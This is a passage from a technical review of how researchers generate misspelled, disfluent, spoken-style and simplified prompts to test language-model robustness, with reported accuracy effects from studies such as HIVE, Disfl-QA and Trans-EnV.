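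Schmidtová and colleagues used rules instead of a list. They started from a 1997 study by Vivian Cook, who sorted the spelling errors of native speakers and learners of English and found that learners made more errors but in similar proportions. Their orthographic generator gives each character a chance of an error, picks a type of error in Cook's proportions, and then picks one of the rules of that type that fit the letter:

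- Omission drops a letter from a pair such as "ck", an "r" before a consonant, or a final "e".
- Insertion doubles a consonant that is not at the start of the word.
- Substitution confuses vowels, especially "a", "e" and "i", or similar consonants such as "s", "c" and "z".
- Transposition reverses two neighbouring vowels, as in "ie" and "ei", or certain other pairs such as "er".
- A remaining category consists of the random typos described above.

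Applied to "paper", these rules can give "papper", "papre" or "peper". Applied to "week", the vowel rule can give the real word "weak".

Their phonetic generator prompts a language model to write English the way a beginner who speaks Arabic, Chinese, German, Polish or Spanish might spell it by ear. The Polish version of an instruction to translate a line into Chinese begins "Translejt de following lajn". Four of the instruction's eight words are misspelled, a far higher rate than in any of the essay collections that Náplava and colleagues measured. The errors are also consistent, unlike those from HELM's method, because they all follow from the sounds and spelling habits of one language.

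Schmidtová and colleagues tested their generators on translation requests, where misspelled instructions did more harm than reworded ones. The translations often changed little. Scores fell mainly because models added explanations, repeated the source sentence or commented on the request, and the scoring program penalized this extra text. A person could usually still find the translation, so the drop in score overstates the harm to a human reader, though not to a program that expects only the translation. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

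HELM's method and the orthographic generator both suit experiments that need a set error rate. The phonetic generator is more useful for studying one group of learners because it imitates a type of writer, but it doesn't let researchers set the number of errors.

### Typos written by a language model

Tran's catalogue offers both rule-made and model-written typos. The rule-made kind, called "realistic typos", mixes keyboard slips with misspellings, missed spaces and wrong capitals. Tran gives early results from a larger study, covering 1,172 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. The program altered only the question, leaving the answer options unchanged, and the average accuracy changed as follows:

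| Edit | Example | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic typos | "hWahc is a chemical change?" | −2.30 |
| Repeated characters | "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?" | −1.88 |
| Confusable words | "off" for "of" | −0.85 |
| Doubled spaces | two spaces between some words | −0.34 |

A 2.30-point loss in accuracy is about 27 questions out of 1,172. A small average loss can hide many more changed answers, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Confusable words changed around fifty answers on each model but left accuracy nearly the same.

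Many of the questions are very short. When a program changes "What best describes skin?" to "Whaft best describeSS skin?", it damages half of the words, and the model in Tran's example switched its answer from "flexible" to "brittle". An average over questions of different lengths therefore combines results from lightly and heavily damaged questions.

Tran includes model-written typos for comparison, because they may affect models differently, but reports no accuracy figures for them. A language model is trained on a lot of misspelled text and is likely to reproduce familiar errors such as "teh" and "recieve", which are probably common in the tested model's training data too. A rule-based program also produces strings like "hWahc" that hardly anyone writes. Model-written typos may therefore reduce accuracy less, although nobody has shown this with the catalogue's two versions.

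The rewriting model may also change more than the spelling. Told to add typos, it might shorten a clause, replace an awkward word or correct an ambiguity in the original. Romanou and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their paraphrase results, where GPT-4o's rewriting may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Its paraphrases lowered most of their models' scores by less than a point, though GPT-5 lost 4.6 to 5.7 points on the same kind of change.

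Errors are also harder to control when a model writes them. A rule-based program with a fixed random seed gives the same output every time and can report every edit it made. Tran excludes model-written rewrites from the catalogue's guarantee of repeatable output. A researcher who uses them should save the altered prompts, count the errors, and compare the numbers in each prompt with those in the original. Even with these checks, the researcher cannot set the error rate in advance.

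### Phones, autocorrect and Chinese

Both MulTypo and HIVE model a physical keyboard. MulTypo's developers acknowledge that people make different errors on phones and that autocorrect interferes with those errors differently there. Hu and colleagues note the same limitation for thumb keyboards and tablets. HIVE's extra-key operator imitates a wide thumb, but it still chooses letters from the QWERTY layout alone.

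Some of MulTypo's rules fit phones badly. It takes neighbouring keys only from the same row, based on a 1964 study of typists, but a thumb can also land on the row above or below. It also bans swaps between letters typed by the same hand. This assumes ten fingers with fixed keys, but many people type with two thumbs or one finger. The ban is questionable on desktops too, for people who never learned to touch-type. Even the best typing data underrepresent these people, because most of the desktop volunteers whom Dhakal and colleagues recorded had taken a typing course.

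Autocorrect changes which errors reach the model. A phone would probably correct "paoer" to "paper", or occasionally change it to "power", which is harder to detect than the typo. A realistic generator of phone errors would need to make the slip and then imitate the correction software, including its mistakes. None of the generators above does the second step. The closest they come is swapping "off" for "of" or "weak" for "week". These swaps are mild because readers recognise them at once. Replacing a content word with an unrelated one could do considerably more harm.

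Keyboard models fit Chinese typing even less well. Most people type the sound of a word in Pinyin, a system for writing Chinese in Latin letters, and then choose the intended characters from a list. Typing "zai" brings up both 在 ("at") and 再 ("again"). Someone who picks the wrong one still enters a correctly formed character, so the text contains no misspelled word. Someone who mistypes the Pinyin gets a list for a different sound. Japanese typists make a similar choice when they convert typed sounds into characters.

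MulTypo leaves out Chinese for this reason. Its developers suggest simulating the intermediate steps, with typos in the Pinyin and wrong choices from the list. That would require a working model of the input software, because the list depends on the surrounding words and often on what the user has typed before.

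## Generating disfluent and spoken-style prompts

A dictated question has no typing errors, but its transcript may contain hesitations, restarts and the loose grammar of speech. Experimenters imitate such transcripts by using a program to insert fillers into the written question without changing its other words, or by using a language model to rewrite the whole question as a person might say it aloud.

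### Inserting fillers and rewriting the question

Hu and colleagues use both methods in HIVE. Their rule adds a filler such as "um", "like" or "you know" at the start of the question and after every fourth word. For the rewrites, they gave Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, a speaking style, a list of fillers, a target filler rate and two worked examples. They also told it not to answer the question or change any number, name or unit.

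HIVE's casual register imitates podcasts, with fillers at about 5% of words plus false starts and self-corrections. The prepared-talk one imitates lectures, with complete sentences and fillers at about 1.5%. Hu and colleagues tuned the two to PodcastFillers, a podcast collection, and TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks. Applied to the Miguel question, the methods give something like this:

| Version | Prompt |
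| --- | --- |
| Clean | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week. Each pad has 30 sheets. How many sheets does he use in 4 weeks? |
| Fillers by rule | Um, Miguel uses 2 pads um, of paper a week. Uh, each pad has 30 like, sheets. How many sheets you know, does he use in I mean, 4 weeks? |
| Casual | Um, so, like, Miguel uses two pads of paper, you know, a week, and each pad, it has, uh, thirty sheets, right, so how many sheets does he use in, uh, four weeks? |
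| Casual, fillers deleted | So, Miguel uses two pads of paper, a week, and each pad, it has, thirty sheets, so how many sheets does he use in, four weeks? |
| Prepared talk | So, Miguel uses two pads of paper each week, and each pad has thirty sheets. How many sheets does he use in four weeks? |

The rule inserts fillers without regard to grammar, so one can land between "30" and "sheets", where few speakers would pause. "I mean" normally signals a correction, but here it doesn't introduce one. The 22-word question also contains six fillers, or about 27 per 100 words, far more than the roughly six disfluencies of all kinds per 100 words that Bortfeld and colleagues counted in conversation.

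The rewriting model missed its target too. Across the six benchmarks, the average question grew from 41 words to 69 in the casual register and contained about eight filler tokens. That is 12 per 100 words, more than twice the requested rate, although a phrase like "you know" may count as two tokens. The model also joined separate statements into one long sentence, so full stops fell from 2.4 to 0.8 per question and commas rose from 2.2 to 18.3.

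### Requested and delivered hesitations

Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Prompts versus Rules*. They build simulated callers to test voice agents at Dialpad, a phone software company. They took 299 points in recorded test calls and asked three models to write the caller's next reply with natural disfluencies occasionally, in about half the sentences, or in most sentences. They also applied a rule to fluent replies that may insert a filler or repeat the start of the next word at each gap between words, but avoids email addresses and numbers. The table gives fillers per 100 words.

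| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt: occasionally | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Prompt: half the sentences | 3.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Prompt: most sentences | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Rule at a quarter, half, three quarters and full strength | 2.8, 4.7, 6.5, 8.4 | the same | the same |

The same prompt produced about twice as many fillers from one model as from another, and asking for "most sentences" instead of "half" made almost no difference for two of the three models. GPT-4o mini and Gemini put more than half their fillers on the first word of the reply, compared with 11% to 16% for the rule. HIVE's casual version of the Miguel question likewise opens with three fillers in a row. The prompt asked for false starts, but none of the models produced a longer restart, and the rule cannot produce one.

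Wang and colleagues did not compare these outputs with the speech of human callers, so their results show that a rule is easier to control than a rewriting model, but not that it sounds more like a person. An experimenter who uses a rewriting model should therefore count the fillers in its output and report that figure instead of the one requested in the prompt.

The rewriting prompt in *UltraVoice* (2025), which prepares training data for voice assistants, instructs the model to use fillers "sparingly" and to turn requests containing code or formulas into friendlier questions. The second instruction may suit training, but in a matched-pair test it would change the task and make the answer key wrong.

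### Two tests of the fillers

The casual register lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average across HIVE's five models and six benchmarks, and the prepared-talk register lowered it by about half as much. The casual version differs from the clean one in its fillers, length and sentence structure, so this result alone doesn't show which of them caused the drop. Hu and colleagues therefore ran two controls, one that adds fillers by rule to the clean question and one that deletes them from the casual version. Neither control uses a language model, which could accidentally reword the question.

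| | No fillers | Fillers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written structure | 0 (the clean question) | −2.6 |
| Spoken structure | −4.8 | −4.6 |

Adding fillers to a clean question lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. If fillers did the same harm in spoken text, deleting them should have raised accuracy by about as much. Instead, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, a difference indistinguishable from zero given its standard deviation of 1.1 points over the 25 runs (five models with five seeds each).

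Hu and colleagues conclude that fillers are enough to lower accuracy, but that accuracy can also fall without them. If run-on grammar already causes the model to get a question wrong, removing the "ums" won't correct the answer. This can explain the whole result only if the spoken structure alone causes errors on nearly every question that fillers could make the model get wrong. That is possible if the same borderline questions fail under almost any change.

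The controls don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the rewriting model's fillers were harmless from the start, so deleting them could not undo any harm. The rule adds about nine fillers to a 41-word question at fixed intervals, often in the middle of a phrase, while the model spreads about eight over 69 words and tends to place them where a speaker might pause. The stripped questions also still have 8.5 commas on average, about four times as many as the clean ones, so they look like neither careful writing nor speech. Inserting a few well-placed fillers into otherwise clean questions would help separate these explanations.

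The effect also varied by model. Adding fillers to clean questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B to 54.9%, close to its 54.7% on casual speech, but phi-4 barely changed.

### How spoken phrasing misleads a model

To see what goes wrong, Hu and colleagues read the worked solutions of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. They took the 20 questions that the model answered correctly in the clean version and incorrectly in the casual one, where a language model acting as judge had found the meaning unchanged, and sorted the failures by hand:

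| Failure | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Attaches a fact to the wrong thing, or drops it | 11 |
| Loses track of what the question asks | 5 |
| Reasoning goes off course | 1 |
| The rewrite had in fact changed the meaning | 3 |
| Arithmetic slip | 0 |
| Answer in the wrong format | 0 |

In one of the 11, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and two DVDs have already been played 356 and 135 times. Given the clean version, the model applied the limit to each disc and correctly got (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509. The casual version stated the limit in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied a single limit to both discs, getting 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509. The arithmetic is correct in both, but the second calculation solves a different problem. In another case, a woman gives equal numbers of books to her four children, and in the run-on version the model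 took the gift to be dollars.

The missing full stops alone don't seem to have caused the trouble. When Hu and colleagues removed all capitals and punctuation from clean questions, average accuracy fell by less than two points. The wording of a carefully written question still shows where one statement ends and the next begins, whereas disfluent wording such as "and each pad, it has, and then" does not.

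Twenty failures from one model on one benchmark are a small sample, and some may have nothing to do with speech. At HIVE's noise floor, about 15 of 200 answers change between identical runs. If half of those go from right to wrong, seven or eight of the 20 could have failed without any rewording. Hu and colleagues didn't classify failures caused by typing errors or inserted fillers, so it is unclear whether misplaced facts are typical of speech or of any altered question.

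### Why another study found fillers harmless

Zhu and colleagues inserted fillers at rates of 5% to 30% into questions from four benchmarks and concluded that fillers are close to harmless. On GSM8K, their four models averaged 68.6% accuracy on clean questions, 68.2% with fillers at the 10% rate and 69.1% at the 30% rate. Hu and colleagues, however, count fillers as a cause of lost accuracy. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference.

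The doses differ greatly. In the control experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the fillers lengthened the average question from 59 tokens to 63, or 7%. HIVE's rule lengthens it by 46%, more than six times as much. HIVE's fillers cost 3.4 points on GSM8K. If the loss were proportional to the number of added tokens, the smaller dose would cost:

3.4 × 7 ÷ 46 ≈ 0.5 points

Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.4 points at the 10% rate. The two studies agree at that rate, and the apparent conflict comes from describing a very small loss as none.

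The 30% rate is harder to reconcile. Three times as many fillers should lower accuracy by about 1.5 points, but it rose by half a point. The number of fillers probably didn't triple, though. Zhu and colleagues insert fillers only at natural pauses, and a short question has few pauses. They also report that filler prompts stay close to the length of the clean prompts at every rate. Placement itself could also matter, because a filler at a pause doesn't interrupt a phrase. Neither study varied the number of fillers and their placement separately.

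In *VocalBench-DF*, a benchmark of spoken questions, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) added fillers at three levels of severity. They had a speech synthesiser read the questions aloud, transcribed the audio with the speech recogniser Whisper and gave the text to a language model. As the fillers increased, GPT-4o kept 99%, 96% and 93% of its normal accuracy, and the smaller GPT-4o mini kept 97%, 93% and 88%. Whisper's transcription errors may account for part of the loss.

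The number of fillers added therefore explains most of the disagreement. The smaller amount, four extra tokens, is two to four fillers in a question of roughly 45 words, which is about the rate in ordinary conversation. For people who say "um" that often, the fillers alone probably lower these models' scores by less than a point.

### Corrections written by people

Self-corrections are different because they put a wrong word into the question. "How many pads, no, sheets does he use in 4 weeks?" has the answer 240, but a model that misses the correction will answer 8.

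The best-known collection of such questions is *Disfl-QA* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2021), built from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Linguistic experts rewrote each question with a disfluency that a speaker might plausibly produce, taking the wrong words from the passage. One example begins "What is the name of the desert wait the water body". They were told not to use "um" or "uh", because software detects these relatively easily. More than 65% of the 11,825 questions contain corrections and about 30% contain restarts. Disfl-QA and HIVE's filler rule therefore cover almost entirely different kinds of disfluency.

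Models of the time did much worse on disfluent questions. T5, a language model trained on fluent SQuAD questions, scored 89.6 on fluent questions and 61.6 on disfluent ones (the score measures word overlap with the correct answer). Most of the drop came from T5 wrongly classifying answerable questions as unanswerable, which it did for 1,091 disfluent questions but only 71 of their fluent versions. A version trained only on answerable questions, which therefore always gave an answer, lost 13 points instead of 28. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the losses is now mostly of historical interest.

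Gupta and colleagues compared human-written corrections with automatic ones. Experts took 2.5 minutes to write each question, or nearly 500 hours for the whole set. The automatic version came from a program that picks a wrong word of the same type from the passage and inserts it with a phrase such as "no I mean". Some results are absurd, such as a question about "a prominent Saint Nicholas no I mean Huguenot in Holland". The automatic questions were still nearly as hard for T5, which scored 65.3 on them and 61.6 on the human-written ones. Training T5 further on the automatic questions raised its score on the human-written ones to 82.3. An experimenter who doesn't have hundreds of hours for writing can therefore generate corrections by rule, although they will be somewhat easier than human ones.

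### What text alone leaves out

HIVE's spoken-style prompts are produced as text, so they contain no misheard words, accents or background noise. Hu and colleagues built a version that converts the text to synthetic speech and back, but chose not to run it because they expected the synthetic voice to be so clear that the recogniser would return nearly the same text.

Figures from Liu, Hou and colleagues suggest otherwise. GPT-4o answered 64.4% of their questions correctly from the original text, 60.7% from Whisper's transcripts of fluent synthetic speech, and 58.1% from those of an older recogniser, Wav2Vec. Speech recognition alone therefore lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 6.3 points before they added any disfluency, about as much as the whole casual register did in HIVE. Their questions are short trivia items, though, so one misheard name can ruin a question.

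Text-only substitutes for recognition errors lower scores much less. HIVE swaps at most three words per question for sound-alikes, leaves number words alone and finds a loss of about 0.3 points. When Zhu and colleagues made similar swaps, Llama 3.3 70B's score on 100 GSM8K questions fell from 95% to 93% or 94%. A reader can easily restore "week" from "weak". But if a recogniser transcribes "thirty" as "thirteen", Miguel's answer becomes 104, and nothing in the transcript reveals the mistake.

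Synthetic audio lets researchers inject errors that have no good equivalent in text. For VocalBench-DF, Liu, Hou and colleagues tested 22 models that take speech directly, using 2,300 questions with nine kinds of disturbance. On average, the models kept 89% of their normal accuracy with fillers and 76% with repetitions. They kept 95% when the speaker repeated whole words, but only 65% when the repeated sound could fall anywhere in a word, as in some stutters. An experiment that repeats words in text would therefore miss most of this difficulty.

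On the benchmark's "restart" prompts, models kept only 48% of their normal accuracy overall, but individual models either coped well or fell to around a fifth of their normal accuracy. These prompts put about half a minute or more of irrelevant talk before the question, so they test resistance to distraction more than recovery from a false start like those in Disfl-QA.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 12 people acting out 100 requests to a voice agent, such as booking a flight, mostly on ordinary built-in microphones. An attempt succeeds only if the agent calls exactly the right tools with the right details. Self-corrections were the hardest kind of disfluency for three of the six systems. The best, GPT-Realtime, succeeded on 59% of them. A pipeline of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser succeeded on 18%, compared with 45% on recordings with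 fillers. The self-correction scores rest on only about 20 recordings, and the benchmark has no fluent versions of the same requests, so some of the gap between self-corrections and fillers may reflect harder tasks.

In one recording, a speaker asked for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changed it to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome about two seconds before the speaker had finished. Lin and colleagues report that in the pipeline, Whisper completed its transcript before the correction arrived, so GPT-4o never received the new destination. A text experiment cannot reproduce this failure because it gives the model the whole sentence at once. It can test whether the model interprets a correction, but not whether it waits for one.

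Most of this evidence is in English, but *Mind the Pause* (2026) tested Hindi, Marathi and Bengali. Native speakers rated two small models' answers to questions about fluent and disfluent sentences, with 100 questions per language. They rated the answers about disfluent sentences lower in all six comparisons. For example, Qwen2.5 3B's average rating in Hindi fell from 2.80 to 2.14 out of 5. The disfluency was in the text the questions asked about, so these results apply best to users who paste in a transcript and ask about it.

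### Dictation tools that rewrite the user's words

Hu and colleagues also imitated dictation tools that tidy a transcript before sending it. They had a model remove fillers and repetitions from the casual questions, fix the grammar and write numbers as digits, while keeping the facts in order and the question at the end. The average loss was 4.5 points when Qwen2.5 7B tidied the transcripts and 5.1 when Llama 3.1 8B did, compared with 4.6 for the untidied transcripts, so tidying did not help overall. A more aggressive rewrite, which compresses the question, caused a much larger loss.

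Part of the loss occurs because tidying sometimes changes what a question asks. A language model judged that 83% of Qwen's tidied versions and 85% of Llama's kept the original meaning, compared with 89% of the casual transcripts they started from. Among questions that kept their meaning, tidying reduced the relative loss slightly, from 7.0% for the raw transcripts to 5.5% with Qwen and 6.4% with Llama.

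These rewriters are small, and a commercial tool may use a much better one. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) lists errors that language models can make when given a plain prompt to correct speech transcripts, such as ignoring the instruction, adding text, repeating a word over and over or returning nothing. A fluent sentence with one altered fact is harder to notice than an empty message.

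Software that only deletes disfluent words avoids most of these failures but may not help much. When Gupta and colleagues ran Disfl-QA questions through such a program, trained on telephone conversations, T5 recovered only 4 of the 28 points it had lost. Hu and colleagues advise developers to remove disfluencies with minimal edits and not to restructure what the user said. Their results support this advice by showing that heavier rewriting does damage, but they give no sign that removing fillers improves accuracy.

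Corrections carry the greatest risk. If someone dictates "Each pad has 20, no, 30 sheets" and the tool keeps the wrong number, the model receives "Each pad has 20 sheets." The raw transcript would have included both numbers and the word "no".

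## Generating simplified prompts

Researchers use "simplification" both for a dictation tool compressing a rambling request and for a user typing a short one, which may send a model almost the same words. They also use it for plain wording and for text without its small words. Reported effects range from no loss to a loss of about a quarter of a model's accuracy, partly because the studies test different changes.

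### Four meanings of simplification

| Meaning | The Miguel question |
| --- | --- |
| Terse request | 2 pads a week, 30 sheets each. How many sheets in 4 weeks? |
| Plain or low-proficiency wording | Miguel use 2 pad of paper in one week. One pad have 30 sheet. How many sheet he use in 4 week? |
| Dropped function words | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper week. Each pad has 30 sheets. How many sheets does he use in 4 weeks? |
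| Compression | How many sheets does Miguel use in 4 weeks if he uses 2 pads of 30 sheets per week? |

Peng and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both used "simplification" to mean terse requests. Peng and colleagues' workers shortened "I want to tour a college in the center of town, what's available?" to "Any college available in the center of town?", and "Entrance fee is not an issue" to "do not care about fee".

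Simplified prompts use easier words and constructions, and sometimes include mistakes a language learner might make. For example, Schmidtová and colleagues changed "Translate this from German to English" to "Make this text in English from German".

Hu and colleagues tested both of the other kinds. Their function-word operator deletes every second article or preposition. The Miguel question has only three ("of", "a" and "in"), so it loses one word. For compression, they gave Qwen2.5 7B the casual spoken version of each question and told it to write the shortest, most direct version, as in a textbook, and allowed it to change the order. The compressed version in the table keeps every fact, but many of the model's other attempts did not.

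### Setting a level without a rate

Researchers can count typos per 100 words because each typo has a correct spelling, but a short request has no correct length to compare it with. For example, "Any college available in the center of town?" is a complete request, and the person who typed it probably never had a longer version in mind.

The number of deleted words is also a poor measure of the damage. The terse Miguel question is nine words shorter than the clean one but has the same answer. Deleting only "a week" from the clean question leaves "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper", so a reader can't tell whether the answer is 60 or 240.

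Researchers therefore define the levels in words. Schmidtová and colleagues asked a language model for ten versions of each prompt as a beginning speaker might phrase it and ten as an intermediate speaker might. They threw out implausible versions and edited others by hand. They made casual versions in the same way at two levels of informality, such as "English version of this pls" and "change lang German -> English". The levels are ordered, but the distance between them is unknown, so nobody can say that the second is twice as informal as the first.

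Peng and colleagues instead varied how much of the test material they replaced with simplified messages. They measured how often a dialogue system had all of the user's requirements right at a given point in the conversation. For requests about tourist attractions, it did so 56.1% of the time with no simplified messages, 39.5% with 10% of the material replaced, and about 38% with 50% or 80% replaced. Most of the drop came from replacing the first 10%, possibly because the system keeps a running record of what the user wants, so one early misunderstanding makes every later turn wrong too.

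### Second-language English by rule

The most detailed method sets the level of simplification by language proficiency. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) rewrites benchmark questions in 18 English dialects and 20 kinds of second-language English. Each second-language version combines one of ten first languages with level A or B of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A (basic) to C (proficient). Level C is left out because it is close to native English.

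The rules for each level come from a catalogue of 1,222 grammatical abilities, each assigned to the level at which learners typically acquire it. To produce level A text, a language model removes the constructions that belong to levels B and C.

Lee and colleagues derived the rules for each first language from learners' essays. They ran a grammar checker on the essays, sorted its findings into 42 categories, such as missing articles and verbs that don't agree with their subjects, and tested which categories were significantly associated with each first language at each level. This gave about ten rules per language. None of the 42 categories concerns word order, so changes in word order presumably arise when the model removes an advanced construction.

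GPT-4 then turned each rule into instructions with a check and an edit. For missing articles, the check asks whether the sentence contains a noun that needs "a", "an" or "the", and the edit deletes the article. The program rewrites a question in this order:

1. It replaces advanced words with easier ones until no more than 15% of the words are above the chosen level. Lee and colleagues picked this limit because at least 90% of the level A and B texts in a graded collection stayed below it.
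2. It discards the question if the vocabulary is still too hard.
3. It applies the grammar rules one at a time in random order, skipping those that don't fit the sentence.
4. After each edit, a second model compares the new version with the original, and the program cancels the edit if the meaning has changed.

The average question goes through two or three successful edits. For example, two rules turn "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert". Three of the eight words are now wrong or missing, or about 37 per 100, compared with the 7 to 13 errors per 100 words that annotators found in essays by English learners. A rule may also edit every word it applies to, while a learner might get the plural wrong once and right the next time.

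The comparison between Joe and Robert depended on the two instances of "as", which the program removed. The meaning check is unlikely to catch this because the second model is instructed to ignore grammar and missing prepositions.

### What the second-language scores measure

On GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark, the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested scored 91.1% to 96.4% on the clean questions and 71.9% to 76.7% on the level A versions. Liu and colleagues used the same program at the same level for eight first languages. GPT-5.2 fell from 96.8% to an average of 77.2%, and the much weaker Llama 3 8B fell from 76.9% to 57.5%, so both lost between 19 and 20 points.

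A similar loss for every model suggests that the rewriting made a large share of the questions unanswerable or changed their correct answers, since we would expect stronger models to lose less if the difficulty lay in reading learners' English. Liu and colleagues' study supports this: human raters found the core content intact in only 60% to 73% of the rewritten prompts, depending on the first language.

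Results were similar on WinoGrande, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.1% on the clean version and 44.6% at level A, which is below chance. The instructions allowed a model to answer "none of the above", which may be a reasonable response when the simplified sentence no longer fits either option. The largest loss Lee and colleagues report, 46.3%, matches Qwen2.5 72B's drop on this benchmark.

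The comparison with clean text is also not fully matched. Only 52% of the questions in MMLU, the broad knowledge test, remained after the vocabulary step at level A, but Lee and colleagues compare the results with the same clean score they use for the dialects, which was calculated without removing questions for vocabulary. This matters less for GSM8K, where 92% of questions remained.

Lee and colleagues name each version after a first language, but "Arabic" here means a list of rules, not the English of Arabic speakers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the errors on these lists are not specific to speakers of one language. The Turkish list includes confusing "effects" with "affects", which native English speakers also do, and the Arabic, French, German and Italian lists all include "couple times" for "a couple of times".

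The lists also differ in how often their rules apply. The table shows the average number of edits Lee and colleagues report per GSM8K question, alongside GPT-5.2's accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

| Setting (level A) | Edits per question | GPT-5.2 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1.15 | 87.4% |
| Mandarin | 2.02 | 76.0% |
| German | 2.15 | 81.5% |
| Arabic | 3.06 | 71.7% |
| Japanese | 3.20 | 80.6% |
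| Portuguese | 3.30 | 72.1% |
| Russian | 3.53 | 75.6% |
| Spanish | 3.53 | 72.6% |

Lee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how much training text each first language has and partly to its distance from English. But the ranking they use puts Spanish and Portuguese in the same "easiest" group as French, and both did far worse. The number of edits is a simpler explanation, though Japanese doesn't fit it well. A developer who used this table to rank how well a model serves French and Spanish speakers would mostly be comparing lists of rules.

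### Simplified instructions for translation

Schmidtová and colleagues tested milder changes, altering only the instruction in four translation prompts that teams had used in a 2024 competition. Six models translated 500 segments for each of three language pairs (Czech–Ukrainian, German–English and English–Chinese). Two were commercial (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and four were open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, EuroLLM and TowerInstruct). They measured quality mainly with COMET, a program trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

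The table shows their correlations between prompt similarity and translation quality for each prompt. A negative value means that quality tended to rise as the wording moved away from the original.

| Error type | Prompt with headings | Long prompt asking for a literal translation | Short prompt with labelled lines | One plain sentence | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformly random typos | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
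| Phonetic spelling | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Realistic spelling errors | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Casual register | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.31 | −0.17 | 0.44 |
| Simplified phrasing | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.67 | 0.18 |

They also tried mixtures of spelling errors with casual or simplified phrasing. From the averages, they conclude that spelling errors do the most harm and simplified phrasing the least. As with their ranking of typos, a correlation can't establish that. This invented example, with quality on a scale of 0 to 100, shows how misleading it can be:

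| Similarity to the original | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Correlation | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error A | 85 | 84 | 83 | 82 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Error B | 85 | 70 | 78 | 60 | 0.80 | 25 |

Error A has the higher correlation but does far less damage. The correlation also depends on the range of changes tested. Schmidtová and colleagues generated 200 misspelled versions of each prompt, from nearly clean to badly garbled, but at most about 20 simplified ones. If the simplified versions all stay fairly close to the original, chance differences between them can hide a real trend and pull the correlation towards zero.

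The average of 0.18 also combines opposite results for different prompts. Simplified phrasing was associated with lower quality for three of them and with higher quality for the plain sentence, "Translate the following text from German to English." Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that the original version of this prompt was poor. A simplified instruction may be better or worse than the one it replaces.

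This fits their other main finding, that the choice of prompt affected quality more than most realistic errors did. The best prompt also differed between models. GPT-4o mini tended to do well with the prompt that had headings, while the other models often copied parts of it into their answers. The plain sentence was the best prompt for EuroLLM and Qwen, but it made Gemini translate into the wrong language more often. A prompt with no instruction, only the language names and the text, worked reasonably well but not as well as the best prompts. The study tested four full prompts on one task, so it is limited evidence about prompts in general.

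COMET can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. Schmidtová and colleagues therefore measured the share of outputs in the right language, which fell for every model when errors were severe.

They repeated the spelling test on a second task, in which GPT-4o mini graded other systems' translations. The correlation was similar (0.43) when they compared its average grades for whole systems with human grades. For single sentences it was only 0.09, but the model's grades for single sentences agreed poorly with human grades even when the prompt was clean.

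An instruction of this kind contains little information beyond the language names and the source text, so rewording the rest can remove almost nothing the model needs. These results therefore don't carry over to questions whose wording contains the facts needed to answer them.

### Short requests and everyday words

In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested slot filling, which means marking details such as cities and prices in a request. The workers had been told to keep the important details in the requests used for the test. The table lists F1 scores for ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

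| Type of request | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 71.4 | 43.1 |
| Simplified | 65.5 | 40.1 |
| Speech errors | 60.0 | 39.3 |
| Paraphrased | 55.6 | 38.4 |
| Wordy | 55.6 | 37.2 |
| Typos | 40.7 | 34.3 |

Simplified requests lowered both models' scores the least. Dong and colleagues suggest that a shorter sentence gives a model fewer places to mark something wrongly, whereas wordy requests led ChatGPT to mark too much. With only 30 requests of each type, a 6-point difference may come from a few labels. When the researchers added worked examples of whole sentences to the prompt, ChatGPT scored 73.0 on simplified requests and 68.2 on clean ones, reversing the earlier order.

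Peng and colleagues had found a much larger loss in 2020. Their best system tracked the user's requirements correctly 53.2% of the time on standard conversations and 37.2% on simplified ones. Accuracy also fell to 40.3% on paraphrases and 38.2% on wordier messages. The system had learned each kind of task from only 50 tidy conversations, so the main problem was probably unfamiliar wording rather than brevity.

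Everyday vocabulary also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) replaced medical terms with the words patients use, taken from a published vocabulary. They tested four small models on 100 items from each of three sets: biomedical research questions, medical exam questions, and tweets to sort by their attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. Average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 61.9%, which they report as a loss of 1.4 points. Mistral 7B lost the most, at 2.7 points, and GPT-4.1 nano lost nothing.

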